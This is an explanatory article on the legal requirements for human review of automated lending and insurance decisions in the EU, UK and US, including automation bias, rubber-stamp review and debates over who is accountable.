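As the court summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

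For the couple, a useful explanation would be that the bank counted their income as zero and would have approved the loan if it had counted the severance pay. They would then know to contest how the bank calculated their income, which they couldn't learn from "insufficient creditworthiness".

This right is limited to automated decisions, so if the adviser had studied the file properly and refused the loan herself, the couple's claim to an explanation under this part of the GDPR would be weaker. Two newer laws narrow the gap. Under the EU's revised consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a similar right to an explanation when a firm bases a significant decision on certain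 high-risk AI systems.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The change took full effect on 5 February 2026. It doesn't apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

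British lenders also have more freedom to automate. They no longer need one of the three exceptions unless they use sensitive data, such as health records, but they can't rely on the legal basis known as recognised legitimate interest. In return, they must tell applicants about automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describing a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards."

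The same act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services than for lenders, who have to show that someone was meaningfully involved. An intelligence service's decision is "entirely automated" only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never did.

In draft guidance from March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO sets out what this requires. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This must happen in every case, and the firm should keep a record of it. If the German bank were in Britain, the people around its traffic light would probably fare as follows:

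| Person | Meaningful involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who set the rules | No | Acted before there was any individual case |
| Adviser who only enters the data | No | The system still makes the decision |
| Adviser who can't depart from a red light | No | Has no authority to change the result |
| Auditor who checks one file in 20 | Not for the other 19 | Nobody reviewed them |
| Analyst who reassesses a yellow-light file | Yes, if suitably trained | Can change the result before it takes effect |
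| Employee who hears a complaint after the refusal | Not in the original decision | Comes too late, but can provide the human intervention that the applicant may request |

The manager's row is debatable. The ICO accepts that software sometimes makes no decision of its own and only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop takes. A rating that weighs someone's income, expenses and account history seems to go well beyond that, even if it uses no machine learning.

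The ICO's criteria cover the conditions of review but not its results. Under them, a trained analyst with full authority could read every file, accept nearly all the tool's errors and still count as meaningfully involved. Firms also seem unsure how to meet the existing standard. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice (*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026)), and ministers can define meaningful involvement more precisely by regulation.

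### Rulings on nominal review

The clearest ruling on nominal human review came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had made the decisions. The court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR protected the drivers.

Regulators have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for refusing to give a man specific reasons after its software turned down his credit card application, though he had a high income and a good credit record. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000 in 2025 in a similar case. Both decisions were openly automated, so the authorities didn't have to judge whether a reviewer had contributed to them.

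There seems to be no equally clear ruling against a lender or insurer that passed off rubber-stamping as human judgment. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth over nursing-home care could produce one, but it has no verdict yet. The Dutch central bank based its fine against bunq on poor human review, but it applied money-laundering law and didn't blame an AI tool.

Such cases are hard to bring because a reviewer's signature looks the same whether or not the review was careful. A refused applicant can't see how long the reviewer had the file open. The public knows how quickly Cigna's doctors signed denials only because journalists obtained internal records.

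### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the risk, reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, especially when people use its recommendations to make decisions.

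Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets separate duties for the deployer, meaning the bank or insurer that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An adviser who can't override a red light from the system would not meet this standard.

These duties apply to systems used to assess people's creditworthiness, and to those used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The act exempts tools for detecting financial fraud from the credit category, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include a bank's ordinary monitoring for money laundering. Article 14 therefore offers little protection to the compliance analysts who may be most exposed to automation bias because their tools are so often right.

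Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a modest remedy, since general warnings seemed to achieve little in the European Commission's own experiment and others. Workload, targets and penalties for overriding the tool probably matter more, and the deployer controls all three. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch, although a bank could choose to do so as part of its oversight.

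These duties do not bind lenders yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a European borrower who wants to challenge a human review that was only nominal must rely mainly on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

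### Refusal notices in the United States

Under American law, a lender must give specific reasons for refusing credit whether a model, a person or both made the decision. A person's signature on a model's decision therefore doesn't weaken the borrower's right to an explanation, whereas it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. But these American rules give the borrower no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

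If the couple had applied to an American lender, the notice might have said "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This could accurately describe what the model did without revealing that the lender had overlooked the severance pay. If the lender used a credit report, it would also have to name the bureau that supplied it, so the couple could get a copy and dispute any errors. This wouldn't help them much either, because the severance pay was never in the bureau's records.

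The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is too complex to understand. In 2023, it said that lenders can't tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that wasn't the actual reason. The bureau has since become much less willing to regulate through guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. The circulars are therefore not a reliable sign of how it will enforce the law today. But the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and applies regardless of the circulars.

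### What American bank supervisors look for

Bank supervisors care whether a model could cause the bank losses, whatever the borrower is told. In April 2026, three American agencies adopted the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It replaces their main guidance on the subject, SR 11-7 from 2011, and a 2021 statement on models used in money-laundering compliance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

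SR 26-2 contains nothing about reviewers who override a model's recommendation. The closest passages concern adjustments to a model that no longer performs as expected, and records that help a bank track exceptions. The 2011 guidance told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how they turned out, and it treated a high override rate as a possible sign that the model needed revision. Banks can still do this, and it would be unwise to stop.

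Applying the old passage would have revealed only part of the problem anyway, because a reviewer who accepts everything produces no overrides to analyse. A low override rate would have looked reassuring.

Under SR 26-2, monitoring means checking whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change, and comparing its output with actual outcomes. These checks cover only the model. A credit model could pass them even if the officers using it accept its bad recommendations and the ones they override are mostly sound. Under the same guidance, a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, which gives an examiner some basis for asking how staff treat its output.

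The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning that independent experts with enough standing to force changes should examine the model critically. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". A loan officer needs the same three things to challenge a single recommendation, but the guidance applies them to the people who examine the model.

Many of the tools reviewers see fall outside SR 26-2. It excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to set suitable controls under their general risk management. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. A language model that drafts a credit memo is therefore out of scope, and a simple sanctions-list matcher and the German bank's traffic light probably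 are too. According to KPMG, the agencies intend to ask for public comments on generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned.

### Can human review make matters worse?

Critics argue that a rule requiring human review can do harm even when everyone obeys it. Ben Green, who also worked on the 2019 lending experiment with online workers, surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can say that a person will catch the errors, and that they let the agency and its vendor escape blame. Green would require the agency to justify using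 the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. A bank's models don't need public approval, but its board or supervisor could demand the same evidence.

Madeleine Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator."

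The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, quotes her in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper lists assumptions about oversight that often prove false, including that reviewers have real authority. Its examples include Polish job centres, where software sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

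The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default". Where staff rely heavily on a tool's recommendations, the firm should treat the tool as though it were deciding alone and build effective oversight on that basis. This is practical advice, as the EDPS expressly offers no legal interpretation. When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants firms to look for causes in the system's alerts, procedures and design before blaming the person using it.

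In the earlier compliance example of 10,000 alerts, the tool's advice to close an alert was so rarely wrong that an analyst had little reason to question it. If a closure she approved later turned out to have hidden a serious crime, her name would be on the decision, even though she had no say over the tool's threshold, her daily quota or whether anyone would check her work.

There is little evidence that financial firms use reviewers as scapegoats. In the cases described so far, the authorities fined companies, such as bunq and Commonwealth Bank, and patients sued an insurer. The former naviHealth coordinator says she lost her job partly for departing from the tool's estimates, rather than for following them. But firms usually discipline staff in private, so a lack of public cases doesn't show that scapegoating is rare.

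### The case for a named person

Defenders of human review can accept much of this criticism and still want a named person involved. An appeal needs someone who can consider a new fact and change the result. The couple could explain the severance pay to an adviser with authority over the file, but a score would stay the same until someone changed the data or the rule. A named person also gives a court or regulator someone to question, and makes it harder for a firm to say the computer decided.

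The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) make a broader version of this argument in *Humans in the Loop*. They warn that combining people and algorithms can easily bring out "the worst of both worlds", a passage the EDPS quotes. But they also give reasons for involving a person that have little to do with catching errors, such as justifying a decision, treating the applicant with dignity, and making sure someone is accountable. A reviewer who rarely improves on the tool may still serve these purposes.

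The argument is strongest for appeals, where the reviewer has new information and a reason to reconsider, although appeals help only the people who make them. The argument is weaker for requiring a signature on every file. Telling airline pilots they were accountable for their performance did not significantly reduce their errors, and signing a file doesn't give the reviewer more time or authority.

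It also matters who is named as responsible. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each of their main responsibilities, and regulators can take action against that manager if something goes wrong that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. A senior manager can try to prevent the next error by changing the model, hiring more reviewers or abolishing a sales target. If the front-desk adviser is the only person named, responsibility falls on someone who can do none of these things.

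### Regulators' doubts in 2026

Some financial regulators now seem to favour this wider form of responsibility. In May 2026, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials thought having people check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as the firms would have done before using AI. One version of the article attributes these views to executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. Another names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Financial Stability Board. The officials' comments did not change any rules.

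Firms had already raised similar concerns in February. According to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026), they told the Bank of England that their usual methods of validating and controlling models were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. Firms have an interest in saying so, because checking every output is expensive.

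If the German bank made a senior manager responsible for the whole lending process, that manager would have to answer for the rule that ignored the severance pay and for the number of other applicants it had affected. But the manager wouldn't read the couple's file, so the couple would still need someone at the bank with the authority to reopen it.
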